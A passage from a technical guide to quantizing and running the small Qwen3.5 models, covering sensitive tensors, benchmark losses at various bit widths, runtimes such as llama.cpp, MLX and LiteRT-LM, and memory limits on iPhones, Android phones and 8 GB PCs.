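### Which parts of the hybrid are sensitive

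Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software and popular GGUF files, keeps the important layers of its "Dynamic" files at higher precision. In a 4-bit Dynamic file, these layers are at 8 or 16 bits, according to Unsloth's guide to running the models. To find them, Unsloth tested 121 configurations with different bit widths for different types of tensor.

Unsloth scored each configuration by KL divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, with zero meaning no difference. It gave most weight to the 99.9th percentile, the value that only one token in a thousand exceeds, because a few badly wrong tokens can ruin an answer even when the average divergence is low.

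The ssm_out tensor, the matrix through which a Gated DeltaNet layer passes its result back to the rest of the model, was the most sensitive to quantization. Storing it at 2 bits raised the divergence sharply, though an imatrix reduced the damage considerably. The attention tensors were also especially sensitive. The feed-forward "up" and "gate" tensors tolerated 3 bits, and the "down" tensor was slightly more fragile.

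MXFP4, which needs only 4.25 bits per weight, did much worse than Q4_K on several attention and DeltaNet tensors. Unsloth has removed it from three of its mixed files for the larger Qwen3.5 models. This is evidence against using the published MXFP4 conversions of the 4B model, although Unsloth didn't test that model.

All of this testing used the 35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with more than eight times as many weights as the 4B. The small models have the same two kinds of attention layer but no experts, so the advice on DeltaNet and attention tensors probably carries over better than the advice on feed-forward tensors. Some people who convert the small models already assume the advice carries over. *Qwen3.5 9B unsloth mlx*, for example, bases its layer-by-layer choices on Unsloth's results.

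Keeping ssm_out at higher precision adds proportionally more to the file size of a small dense model than to that of the 35B-A3B, where Unsloth calls the space saved by compressing it "minuscule". In the 4B, this matrix has 4,096 × 2,560 weights in each of 24 layers, for a total of about 252 million, or 6% of the text model. Raising it from 4.5 to 8.5 bits per weight adds about 126 MB to the file. The same change adds about 38 MB in the 2B. These increases are small next to files of 1 to 3 GB, so the change is probably worth making.

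The two small projections that compute α and β, which control fading and writing in the gated delta rule, take the least extra memory to protect from quantization. In the 2B model, they have only about 1.2 million weights together. According to *QDA* (2026), most public checkpoints of these hybrids leave them at 16 bits. An error in α also builds up from token to token. After 100 tokens, 37% of an entry is left if α is 0.99, but only 13% if α is 0.98.

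*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that the DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with the same design, still work when both their weights and their inputs have 4 bits. It attributes this to the layers' gating and self-correction, which limit how far errors can spread. This result is consistent with Unsloth's if these layers tolerate 4 bits but degrade below that. Unsloth's strongest warning concerned 2 bits, and a related recipe from the paper's research group keeps the DeltaNet and attention projections at 4 bits while taking the feed-forward layers down to 3.

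Unsloth's comparison also shows how little a file's name guarantees. It lists three Q4_K_M files of the 35B-A3B from different makers:

| Maker | Size | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 18.49 GB | 0.0192 |
| bartowski | 19.77 GB | 0.0182 |
| AesSedai | 20.62 GB | 0.0096 |

The largest file is 12% bigger than the smallest and has half the divergence.

### MLX conversions and Mirai's method

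A standard MLX conversion rounds nearly every text-model matrix to the same bit width, without calibration. *Mixed-precision quantization for MLX* describes mlx-optiq, a tool whose approach is closer to Unsloth's. It measures how much rounding each layer changes the output, then gives the sensitive layers 8 bits and the rest 4. Its developer claims that Qwen3.5-0.8B quantized this way scores 2.3 times as high on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as it does with uniform 4-bit. The developer doesn't give the two scores, and a weak model can more than double a low score by solving a few more problems. Still, a gap that wide would mean that uniform 4-bit rounding badly hurts the 0.8B model's arithmetic.

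A version with better rounding can be incompatible with standard software. TerminatorPower reports that Vanta can't use the mlx-optiq version of the 2B because that version stores the vision encoder in a place the normal MLX software doesn't check. Vanta uses the plain conversion instead, which loads fully.

Mirai does the most processing on each file, in three steps. Its 4-bit format stores a 16-bit scale and only a 4-bit offset for each group of weights. Mirai's model card for the 9B gives a group size of 32, which works out to 4.625 bits per weight.

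Mirai first spreads out the outliers with a Hadamard transform. It takes the weights in blocks of 32, flips some signs at random and mixes each block with a fixed matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude. If one weight in a block is 1.20 and the other 31 are near zero, the transform turns them into 32 values of about ±0.21. The range to cover shrinks from 1.20 to 0.42, so the quantization steps are finer. The runtime applies a matching transform to the inputs, so the two cancel out and the transform loses nothing.

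Mirai then rounds the weights using a method called YAQA and some adjustments of its own. Methods of this kind choose levels that keep the model's output close to the original, rather than rounding every weight to its nearest level.

The last step is a short round of quantization-aware distillation. The quantized model trains on the original model's next-token probabilities, so its weights adapt to the coarse levels quantization allows. This takes far more computing than a normal conversion, and the resulting files need Mirai's Apple-only software.

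### Measured losses at 4 bits and above

Mirai tested its 2B and 4B files on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with thinking mode on. The 2B model's score fell from 61.2% at 16 bits to 57.2% after quantization, and the 4B's fell from 77.7% to 75.9%. An ordinary 4-bit conversion without distillation might well lose more accuracy.

The 16-bit scores are lower than Alibaba's own for the same exam, which are 66.5% for the 2B and 79.1% for the 4B. For the 2B, the two tests of the same weights differ by 5.3 points, more than the 4.0 points lost to quantization. A difference between one person's score for a quantized file and Alibaba's score for the original therefore can't be attributed to quantization alone.

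Most other measurements use perplexity, which is easier to compute. The tester feeds the model ordinary text and records how much probability it gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Two sets of measurements cover the 4B, one from Hob-forge and one from AtomGradient's *Efficient On-Device LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (2026). Both used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

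| Type | AtomGradient: size | Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Hob-forge: size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4.48 GB | 8.5 | +0.2% | 4.60 GB | −0.4% |
| Q6_K | 3.46 GB | 6.6 | +0.5% | 3.55 GB | +0.2% |
| Q5_K_M | 3.11 GB | 5.9 | +1.7% | 3.15 GB | +1.4% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.71 GB | 5.1 | +4.1% | 2.77 GB | +1.6% |
| IQ4_XS | – | – | – | 2.57 GB | +2.3% |
| Q3_K_M | 2.26 GB | 4.3 | +14.6% | – | – |
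| Q2_K | 1.80 GB | 3.4 | +267% | – | – |

The bits per weight are calculated from each file's size relative to AtomGradient's 8.42 GB 16-bit file. All the files contain only the text model. The changes are relative to each tester's own 16-bit perplexity, which was 11.055 for AtomGradient and 9.871 for Hob-forge. Hob-forge's figures are more reliable because it tested on 120 passages, while AtomGradient used only ten passages of 512 tokens.

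In both sets of quantizations, the results barely change down to Q6_K. They differ at Q4_K_M, probably in large part because Hob-forge used an importance matrix (imatrix) for Q4_K_M and IQ4_XS, while AtomGradient mentions none. Hob-forge's Q4_K_M result is even close to that of its Q5_K_M, which had no imatrix.

Hob-forge, however, built its imatrix from the training part of WikiText-2 and then measured perplexity on WikiText-2. Unsloth warns that a file calibrated on Wikipedia text looks better when tested on Wikipedia text and may do less well on chat or code. The actual quality loss from Q4_K_M in everyday use probably lies between the two testers' figures.

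Hob-forge also describes the 0.16 rise at Q4_K_M as within about one standard error, which slightly understates the evidence that the rise is real. The margin of ±0.157 mostly reflects differences between the passages, and every file was tested on the same passages, so much of that variation cancels in a comparison. However, Q8_0 scored a little better than the original, which can only be luck, so differences of 0.04 are not meaningful.

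*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three Qwen3.5 sizes on actual tasks. The 9B solved 81.3% at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits. These scores fit a set of 75 tasks, in which case the two versions differed by one task. The 4-bit 4B scored 8 points higher than the 16-bit version when working as an agent, but 8 points lower when given one attempt. Quantization can't plausibly improve a model by 8 points, so the noise in this test is larger than the effect. The results rule out a collapse at 4 bits, but the test couldn't detect a loss of the size Mirai found.

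*QUASAR* reports much worse results for the 9B. Counathe and colleagues converted the model to NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's server chips, and ran ten tests of hard reasoning, coding and long texts. Plain rounding lowered the average score from 60.9 to 39.4, and training brought it back only to 55.7. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, plain rounding halved the score from 74.5 to 37.3. The versions made without that training often failed to finish their long answers.

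That result shouldn't alarm phone users too much, because this version of NVFP4 also rounds the activations, the intermediate values that flow between layers, to 4 bits. Runtimes for GGUF and MLX files keep them at 8 bits or more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for another family of models, separates the effects of rounding weights and activations in a model with 375 billion weights. The loss disappeared with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

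The experiment does show that KL divergence alone is not enough to judge a quantized file. Of the 9B files made without training, the better one had a lower KL divergence than a file from standard quantization-aware training (0.029 against 0.033), yet it scored 13 points lower on average. *Grid Games* (2026), which tests Qwen3-14B mostly on short questions, finds that two formats with 4-bit weights and activations retain 99% of its average score. Benjamin Marie gives a plausible reason for such gaps in his newsletter, The Kaitchup. Errors can compound over many steps of reasoning, so a model may sound as fluent as before but get long problems wrong. Marie therefore runs Qwen3.5 9B files on 998 prompts from coding, science, maths and general-knowledge tests instead of relying on perplexity.

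The 2B and 4B write very long reasoning in thinking mode, which probably makes them prone to this kind of failure. Alibaba warns that the original 2B can get stuck in thinking loops, but none of these tests counted how often the 4-bit version does.

### Do smaller models lose more?

People who make quantized files often say that quantization harms small models more, and the usual explanation is that a large model has spare capacity to absorb the errors. Mirai's figures fit this claim, with the 2B losing 4.0 points and the 4B losing 1.8. The gap is smaller in relative terms because the 2B had more wrong answers to start with. Its wrong answers rose by about 10%, compared with 8% for the 4B.

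*K2-Horizon* covers a wider range of sizes, with GGUF files and an average over seven tests for each. At Q4_K_M, the 0.9B lost 5.3 points, the 3.7B lost 6.9 and the 7B lost 2.1, while the 32B lost nothing. The two smallest also lost 0.9 to 3.3 points at the milder settings from Q8_0 to Q5_0. The small models lost more than the large ones, but the 3.7B lost more than the 0.9B, so size alone doesn't predict how much a particular model will lose.

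Singh and colleagues looked for quantization damage that general tests might miss. They asked 27 GGUF models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. The models had 0.35 to 14 billion weights, and none was from the Qwen3.5 family. At Q4_K_M, every model with at least a billion weights kept its definitions. At Q2_K, every model under 2 billion that had a usable file lost 20% to 67% of its definitions, while most above 3 billion lost few. In the Qwen2.5 family, whose models share one vocabulary, the 1.5B lost 67% and the 7B lost 4%.

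The damaged models kept using words they no longer recognised. At 2 bits, Granite-4.0-H-1B, which has a billion weights, no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A user would have trouble noticing this kind of error because the sentence reads smoothly. Granite is one of the tested models closer to the small Qwen3.5 models, since it is also a hybrid, though with Mamba-2 layers instead of DeltaNet.

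Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between vocabulary size and damage from quantization (a rank correlation of 0.12). The number of weights predicted the damage much better (0.72). Qwen3.5's very large vocabulary splits fewer rare words into pieces, but these results give little reason to expect that this protects them.

This evidence supports the claim as a rule of thumb. A small model's extra loss is a few points at 4 bits and becomes severe at 2 bits. The 4-bit loss is still small compared with the difference between one model size and the next. Mirai's 4-bit 4B scored 75.9%, nearly 15 points more than the 2B at 16 bits, and its weights take up less space. In the data-engineering study, the 9B at 4 bits was also more accurate, smaller and faster than the 4B at 16. With 3 GB available for weights, the 4B at 4 bits is a better choice than the 2B at 8 or 16.

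### Three bits and two

For the 4B, this rule seems to stop holding at around 3 bits. AtomGradient's Q3_K_M is 0.45 GB smaller than its Q4_K_M, but it raises perplexity by 15%, compared with 4% for Q4_K_M. Its Q2_K saves another 0.46 GB but more than triples perplexity, and AtomGradient calls it practically unusable. The 2B at 6 or 8 bits is about the same size as that file and is very probably the better choice.

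Those files were made without an imatrix, and better methods can recover much of the quality lost at 3 bits. The clearest comparison is from Counathe and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an older Alibaba model of the same size with full attention in every layer. It averaged 68.4 over eight tests at 16 bits.

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 62.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
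| GPTQ (calibration, no training) | 65.7 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| Standard quantization-aware training | 65.2 | 55.0 | 20.5 |
| *QUASAR* training | 66.1 | 59.5 | 34.8 |

At 4 bits, the choice of quantization method changes the score by about 4 points. At 3 bits, it determines whether the model works at all. At 2 bits, even the best training recovers only half of the original score.

A 2-bit model can do reasonably well on simple tests and still be bad at harder tasks. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) applies YAQA, the rounding method that Mirai uses at 4 bits, to the older Qwen3-8B at 2 bits. The model's average on seven question-answering tests fell from 71.0 to 63.7, but its score on HumanEval, which requires writing short working programs, fell from 64.0 to 7.9.

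leok7v has published a 2-bit version of *Qwen3.5-4B* for phones and other devices. It replaces each group of eight weights with the nearest of up to 65,536 preset patterns, rather than rounding each weight separately. The pattern's number is stored in 16 bits, which is 2 bits per weight. Stock llama.cpp can't read this format, so the file works only with its companion software.

The file is 2.10 GiB (about 2.25 GB), which is large for a 2-bit model. The 2-bit weights take up only about 0.9 GB of it. The vocabulary table uses 4 bits per weight, and the vision encoder and multi-token prediction layer use 16. A text-only Q4_K_M file is only half a gigabyte bigger. leok7v publishes no test scores, but warns on the card that the outline of an answer tends to survive better than its details, and that a sound chain of reasoning may contain an arithmetic mistake. They recommend treating the output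 as a draft to check.

Unsloth's guide recommends using at least its 2-bit Dynamic file and repeats this word for word in the instructions for the 9B. The advice makes more sense for the large models. Even for the 35B-A3B, Unsloth's 2-bit Dynamic file has a mean KL divergence of 0.097, seven times that of its 4-bit one. PrismML's Bonsai 27B uses even fewer bits per weight, but it has almost seven times as many weights as the 4B.

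Perplexity is least reliable in this range. Singh and colleagues found two models whose perplexity rose by nearly the same amount at 2 bits (45% and 48%), but one lost 4% of its definitions and the other lost 44%. They also found that files of the same model from two makers were damaged differently. They cite an audit of 305 files in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models, which found that five failed every test. Anyone who needs a 2- or 3-bit file should try that exact file on their own questions first.

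### No official 4-bit version

In March, Artificial Analysis noted that Alibaba had not released its own 4-bit files for these four sizes, and there is no sign in work from later in the year that it has done so since. Mirai in June and Hob-forge in August both started from Alibaba's 16-bit weights. Counathe and colleagues compared their Gemma file with Google's official 4-bit version, but for Qwen3.5-9B they had only baselines they made themselves. An official release could have gone unnoticed, but people who quantize these models for a living would have had good reason to use it.

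Google trained its small Gemma models for 4-bit use before releasing its 4-bit files. In Counathe and colleagues' tests, this had only a slight benefit over a careful conversion, with Google's Q4_0 file averaging 35.6 and the imatrix version 35.2. If the same is true of Qwen3.5, users lose little accuracy by not having an official 4-bit file. However, Alibaba's published scores don't cover any of the 4-bit files in circulation, so users have no common reference for comparing them.

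## Runtimes, apps and the devices they fit

A quantized file runs only in a program that can read its format. GGUF files need llama.cpp or an app built on it, and MLX conversions need an Apple chip. ExecuTorch, the PyTorch project's runtime for phones and other small devices, and Google's LiteRT-LM each have their own format. The runtime and the processor it uses also affect how much memory the model takes. On one iPhone, the same 2B file used up to 1.52 GB on the CPU and 5.33 GB on the GPU.

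| Runtime | What the user downloads | Processor | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | One GGUF file, plus a second for images | CPU, GPU or both | Yes, with the second file |
| MLX | A folder of weights and settings | GPU of an Apple chip | Yes, if the conversion kept the vision encoder |
| LiteRT-LM | One .litertlm file | CPU or GPU | Only in a user's package of the 0.8B |
| ExecuTorch | One .pte file and a tokenizer | CPU | Not yet |

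An app also needs a recent version of its runtime, because the DeltaNet layers required new code. For example, version 1.0.17 of Google's AI Edge Gallery app can import the 0.8B model's LiteRT-LM file but can't start it. According to litert-community, which made the file, the app's runtime is older than 0.15, the first version that can handle the DeltaNet state.

### llama.cpp and its second file for images

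llama.cpp runs on Windows, Linux and Mac computers, and inside phone apps such as PocketPal. It can do all the work on the CPU, or pass some or all of it to a GPU. Unsloth's guide gives settings for Nvidia cards and for CPU-only use, and on Macs llama.cpp uses the GPU by default. If the model is too big for memory, llama.cpp can read parts of the file from the disk as it goes, which is slower.

Image input requires two GGUF files, one for the language model and one for vision. The vision file, which usually has "mmproj" in its name, contains the vision encoder and the projector that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. According to llama.cpp's documentation, the code that prepares images is kept separate from the core library because vision models do this in very different ways.

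Repasar-Labs' *qwen3.5-2b-gguf*, made for an app that extracts details from photos for sales listings, is a typical pair of model and vision files. It lists the Q4_K_M model at 1.19 GB and the vision file at 637 MB. These figures are evidently in binary units, because Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-2B-GGUF* includes files of 1.28 GB and 668 MB, the same sizes in decimal units. The vision file adds about 50% to the size of the 4-bit 2B model. Unsloth's list also has a 1.33 GB file that looks like the same encoder at 32 bits, but phone users have no reason to pick it.

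Some GGUF makers leave out image support, as Hob-forge does in its text-only files of the 4B. A vision file added from another maker should be made for the same model size, because the projector's output has to match the length of the language model's vectors.

### Why GGUF files failed in Ollama

Ollama downloads and runs a model with one command. Its support for Qwen3.5 arrived in stages, so instructions from different months contradict each other.

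PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (5 March 2026) reported that Ollama had added its own packages of all four small sizes and could now run imported Qwen3.5 GGUF files. The same version fixed a crash that occurred when the CPU and GPU shared the work. It also fixed a fault that made the models repeat themselves, although some users had to download their model again.

Yet people who tried Unsloth's files in Ollama got an error. In a discussion on Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF* page, one user passed on the explanation from Ollama's issue tracker. Ollama had two engines at the time, and it sent any model with a separate vision file to the one based on llama.cpp. That engine didn't yet support the Qwen3.5 design. The same model would load without the vision file, so PenguinPulse's report and the users' complaints were both right. For this reason, isotnek published a text-only copy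 of Unsloth's 9B, *qwen3.5:9B-Unsloth-UD-Q4_K_XL*.

Ollama has since switched to llama.cpp for running GGUF files in version 0.30, according to its 5 June announcement, *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026). The new version can import a whole directory of GGUF files and now uses AMD and Intel graphics without extra software, which helps owners of cheap laptops. A later commenter in the Unsloth discussion predicts that the ordinary download command "should just work" from 0.30 on.

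Qwen3.5 GGUF files very probably work in Ollama 0.30 for text. Image support is less certain, because Ollama's announcement mentions neither Qwen3.5 nor vision files, and Unsloth's guide warns that no Qwen3.5 GGUF works in Ollama. The guide's latest listed update is from March, so the warning probably predates version 0.30, but nobody seems to have published a test with images. Hob-forge's August instructions include an Ollama command, but only for text-only files.

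Ollama's own packages are the safer choice for images. frob's *qwen3.5-instruct* offers versions of them with thinking switched off and lists text and image input. The 4B is 3.4 GB, almost exactly the size of a Q4_K_M file plus a 0.67 GB vision encoder, and the 9B is 6.6 GB.

### MLX on iPhones, iPads and Macs

MLX runs on the GPU of Apple's chips. In most apps, such as Locally AI, the user picks a model size and never sees the files. The Mac version of Locally AI didn't have Qwen3.5 at launch, which annoyed one Product Hunt commenter.

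Vanta, another iPhone app, features the 4B on phones with enough memory but only the 2B on 4 GB iPhones. TerminatorPower checked that the 2B file answers questions, describes an image and calls a tool, but tested it on an Apple computer and gives no memory figure for a 4 GB phone.

Whether an MLX model can read images depends on how it was converted, and its settings file can be wrong about this. A post on Apple's developer forum describes a 4-bit 9B model whose settings list a vision encoder that the model file doesn't contain.

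Other conversions leave the encoder out on purpose. droyster's *Qwen3.5-4B-Text-MLX-4bit* removes it from a 4B model, which cuts the download from 2.9 to 2.2 GB. This saves storage but probably not memory in a text-only app, because MLX's text software already discards the encoder before loading the rest of the model.

### LiteRT-LM and ExecuTorch

LiteRT-LM runs on Android, iOS, computers and the web, and each of its models comes as a single file. litert-community's conversions are text-only, with 8-bit weights and a context of at most 4,096 tokens. They also switch thinking off and leave out tool calling, so they lack several features that Alibaba advertised. For image input, krishnaarora22's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-LiteRT* holds the smallest model's separate vision and text parts in a 1.10 GB file.

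ExecuTorch is at an earlier stage. mlboydaisuke's *Qwen3.5-2B-ExecuTorch* is a 1.48 GB file with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit vocabulary table, and the 4B version is 2.81 GB. Both run on the CPU through the XNNPACK library. They allow 2,048 tokens of context and process the prompt one token at a time, so they lose the usual speed advantage of processing prompt tokens in parallel. mlboydaisuke tested each on a Mac with two or three short questions and hasn't measured either on a phone.

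Image support for ExecuTorch was still a draft in April, when barhanc's *feat* (2026) proposed adding it to a toolkit for building phone apps. For now, ExecuTorch suits developers more than people who want a chat app.

### Two sets of memory requirements

The two most quoted lists of requirements differ considerably for the same 4-bit models. Artificial Analysis puts the 0.8B and 2B under 2 GB, the 4B at about 3 GB and the 9B at about 6 GB. Unsloth's guide gives 3.5 GB for the 0.8B and 2B, 5.5 GB for the 4B and 6.5 GB for the 9B.

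| Model | Artificial Analysis | Unsloth | 4-bit GGUF, text only | The same with 8,192 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | under 2 GB | 3.5 GB | about 0.5 GB | under 1 GB |
| 2B | under 2 GB | 3.5 GB | 1.28 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 4B | about 3 GB | 5.5 GB | 2.77 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 9B | about 6 GB | 6.5 GB | 6.0 GB | 6.4 GB |

The last column adds the cache, the DeltaNet state and about 0.1 GB of buffers, the size Hob-forge measured for the 4B. The 0.8B's file size is an estimate from its weight count, and the 9B's cache is assumed to be the same size as the 4B's.

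Artificial Analysis' figures are close to the file sizes, so they cover the memory needed to hold the weights. Unsloth's figures are for the device's combined main and graphics memory, and they include a margin. For the 4B, that margin is big enough for the vision encoder and 32,768 tokens of context. Unsloth also lists the 0.8B and 2B on one line, which makes the 0.8B seem to need much more memory than it does.

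The margin varies, though, from 2.2 GB for the 2B and 2.7 GB for the 4B to only 0.5 GB for the 9B, which has the largest file. The 6.6 GB version of the 9B that accepts images is bigger than Unsloth's total. Neither list leaves room for Windows or a browser.

Unsloth's totals at other bit widths have the same problem:

| Model | 3-bit | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B and 2B | 3 GB | 3.5 GB | 5 GB | 7.5 GB | 9 GB |
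| 4B | 4.5 GB | 5.5 GB | 7 GB | 10 GB | 14 GB |
| 9B | 5.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 9 GB | 13 GB | 19 GB |

Hob-forge measured the 8-bit 4B at 5.4 GiB (5.8 GB) with 32,768 tokens of context, a little over half the 10 GB Unsloth lists. Unsloth also writes in the same guide that 12 GB is enough to run all four sizes in nearly full precision, which contradicts the 13 GB it lists for the 8-bit 9B. Unsloth's table is a cautious guide for the 2B and 4B, but someone buying a machine for the 9B should allow more memory than the table shows.

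At the low end, Aria Compute's *Model Card for Qwen3.5-2B (Aria Quant Bundle, q4)* lists 1.4 GB of memory for the 4-bit 2B model on a phone's CPU. That total is plausible, but the listed 1.1 GB of weights is hard to reconcile with a 16-bit vocabulary table, which alone would take 1.02 GB. Aria Compute's description of a phone with 2 to 3 GB of memory as "tight, but functional" therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

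### The same file on two processors

litert-community measured its files on a 12 GB iPhone 17 Pro.

| Model | File | Peak on the GPU | Peak on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.97 GB | 5.33 GB | 1.52 GB |
| 4B | 4.10 GB | 4.98 GB | 1.70 GB |

litert-community attributes the higher GPU figure to 32-bit activations. The 16-bit version isn't finished for this family of models. The GPU software also expands weights to 32 bits. It can't hold all of them that way at once, since the 2B's 1.88 billion weights would take 7.5 GB.

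The 4B also computes at 32 bits and has more than twice as many weights as the 2B, yet its peak is lower. This suggests that something else matters at least as much. The most obvious difference between the two files is how they handle prompts.

LiteRT-LM processes a prompt in chunks of fixed lengths, and the converter prepares a separate program for each length. The 2B file has eleven programs, for chunks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. The runtime picks the lengths that suit the prompt and pads any chunk it can't fill, but it reserves memory for all eleven.

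litert-community cut the 4B's set to six lengths to stay under the iPhone's memory limit. This brought the peak under 5 GB and made the chunks slightly coarser without changing the answers. The same cut would probably lower the 2B's peak considerably.

### Why the CPU peak is smaller than the file

The 4B model's peak memory use on the CPU, 1.70 GB, is less than half its file size, so the measurement probably leaves out most of the weights.

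Runtimes often memory-map a model file. The system then treats the file as if it were memory and loads each part when the program first reads it, so the program doesn't have to copy the weights into its own memory. Because the original stays in storage, the system can drop those parts at any time and reload them later. BestHub, a site for programmers, explains that iOS classes such memory as clean and doesn't count it toward an app's usage, which consists of the data the app has written, including any that the system has compressed. Apple's *Reducing your app's memory use* makes the same distinction between clean and "dirty" memory.

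litert-community doesn't state how it measured the peaks, but two other results support this explanation. The card for another LiteRT-LM model, *LFM2.5 2.6B*, mentions that the runtime memory-maps its weights on an iPhone. And the 0.8B, whose file is only 0.98 GB, has a higher CPU peak than the 2B, at 1.89 GB. litert-community labels that figure as resident memory, a measure that normally includes the mapped parts of a file currently in memory.

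mlboydaisuke's Core ML conversion of the 2B model runs mostly on the iPhone's Neural Engine, a processor for AI work. Its reported memory footprint is even lower, at about 200 MB, although the model's weights take well over a gigabyte.

A phone with 2 GB of free memory may still run the 4B poorly. A dense model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so if the system keeps dropping them from memory, the phone has to reread them from storage each time. Adding the file size to the peak CPU memory gives a rough upper estimate of memory use: 3.5 GB for the 2B and 5.8 GB for the 4B.

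### The failed load on a Pixel 8a

litert-community also tried the 2B on a Pixel 8a, an Android phone with 8 GB of memory. The GPU software accepted every part of the model, but the phone ran out of memory while preparing it.

The Pixel result rules out this GPU version on that phone but doesn't show whether the CPU version would fit. On its first run, the CPU version writes a rearranged copy of the weights to storage. That copy needs about as much free space as the original file, and the phone's storage was nearly full.

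litert-community didn't try the 4B. The 0.8B's GPU version had already needed more than the roughly 3.8 GB available on the phone, and litert-community expected the 4B's 4.1 GB of weights to leave no room on the CPU either. It recommends phones with at least 12 GB for GPU use on Android.

### Eight questions in one prompt

The lower CPU peak came with worse answers. When litert-community asked its eight test questions one at a time, both models handled them without trouble on both processors. It then put all eight into a single 138-token prompt.

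On the CPU, the 2B model answered three of the eight questions. The 4B model answered six, all correctly, and skipped the other two. On the GPU, both models answered all eight. The 4B's output matched the original model's word for word. The 2B's output matched the original's through the seventh answer, including an arithmetic mistake in the first, but it also answered the eighth question, which the original had left out.

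The CPU and GPU versions use the same weights file, so the likely cause is the precision of the activations. The CPU version rounds them to 8 bits as it runs, while the GPU version keeps them at 32. The 2B model failed in the same way on a Mac and on the iPhone, so a fault in the phone is unlikely.

One prompt is enough to show that a short test with single questions can miss a fault, and that an app's choice of processor can change the answers. It isn't enough to measure how accurate the models are in general. Anyone using the CPU version should ask one thing at a time.

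### The limit on each app

A phone doesn't let one app use all of its memory. On iPhones and iPads, the system sets a memory limit for each app. A process over its hard limit "is immediately killed", according to *memorystatus kills*, a copy of Apple's notes on its system software. The user sees the app close, often without an error message.

Developers can request a higher memory limit by adding a setting called an entitlement to their app. Apple warns that only some devices grant the higher limit and that apps must still work without it. Some models may not run at the default limit. According to *Qwen3.5-2B — Apple Core AI (.aimodel)*, a conversion for another of Apple's runtimes, preparing the GPU version of the 2B model on an iPhone 17 Pro fails at that limit.

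Even the higher limit is well below the memory of the newest iPhones. In the forum post *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a developer using the entitlement measured an app memory limit of 6,144 MB (6 GiB) on both an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB. If that holds generally, the newer phone's extra 4 GB leaves more room for the system and other apps but doesn't allow a larger model.

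The same developer suspected that 12 GB iPads let apps use more memory, but had not measured it. That would explain why Locally AI offers the 9B on certain iPads and not on iPhones. At 4 bits with a short context, the 9B needs about 6.4 GB, which is almost exactly the iPhone limit in decimal units.

Another forum post, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, gives a rough idea of how large a model an iPhone can load. On a 12 GB iPhone, 4-bit models with 7 or 8 billion weights ran, but a 13B model with a 7.32 GB file didn't load. The 9B's file is larger than those of the models that ran and smaller than the 13B's.

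An app can also run out of address space (the range of addresses it can use) before it reaches its memory limit, because a mapped file takes up address space even though its contents don't count towards that limit. The 8-bit version of LFM2.5 has 2.87 GB of weights in one block, more than an iPhone app can map without an entitlement.

A fault in iPadOS 26.4 and 26.5 made this worse. In the forum thread *iPadOS 26.4+ significantly reduced per-app memory limit from 6GB to 3GB*, a developer reported that the memory available to each app on an 8 GB iPad had fallen by half. Apple's engineers examined another developer's crash logs and found that the apps had run out of memory addresses while physical memory was still free. They reported a fix in the fifth beta of iPadOS 26.6. If a model loads on one version of iPadOS but crashes on another, it makes sense to update iPadOS before assuming the model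 file is faulty.

Android phones vary more, and the practical limit depends largely on how much memory the system and other apps leave free. The Pixel 8a's 3.8 GB is less than half of its 8 GB of memory and well below the 6 GiB the developer measured on an iPhone with the same amount.

### A budget for an 8 GB PC

A PC has no such per-app limit, but its operating system takes a larger share of memory. The budget below is for a PC with no separate graphics card and a context of 8,192 tokens. It sets aside an assumed 4 GiB for Windows, background programs and a few browser tabs. Task Manager shows the actual figure for a given machine.

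| In GiB | 2B, 4-bit | 4B, 4-bit | 4B, 8-bit | 9B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and other programs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weights | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| KV cache | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DeltaNet state and buffers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Left over from 8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −2.0 |

The 4B at 4 bits is the largest model that fits on this PC. The spare gigabyte can hold either the vision encoder (about 0.6 GiB) or the extra cache for a 32,768-token context (0.75 GiB), but not both. Thinking mode can use up that context quickly, and Unsloth recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions, so the 4B is easier to run here with thinking off.

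llama.cpp reserves the whole cache when it starts, so the context setting matters even in a short chat. At the full 262,144 tokens, the 4B's cache alone would fill the PC. A user whose machine slows to a crawl should lower this setting before switching to a smaller model.

Hob-forge's table lists the 8-bit 4B as fitting in 8 GB, even with 32,768 tokens of context. That is true of a graphics card with 8 GB of dedicated memory, which the model doesn't have to share with Windows. Such a card should also hold the 4-bit 9B, with roughly 2 GiB to spare. A 4 GB card can hold the 4-bit 4B with up to 16,384 tokens of context.

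### Which sizes fit 4, 6, 8 and 12 GB

The recommendations below are based on these budgets and the app limits. They assume 4-bit files, unless the table lists another bit width, and a context of about 8,000 tokens.

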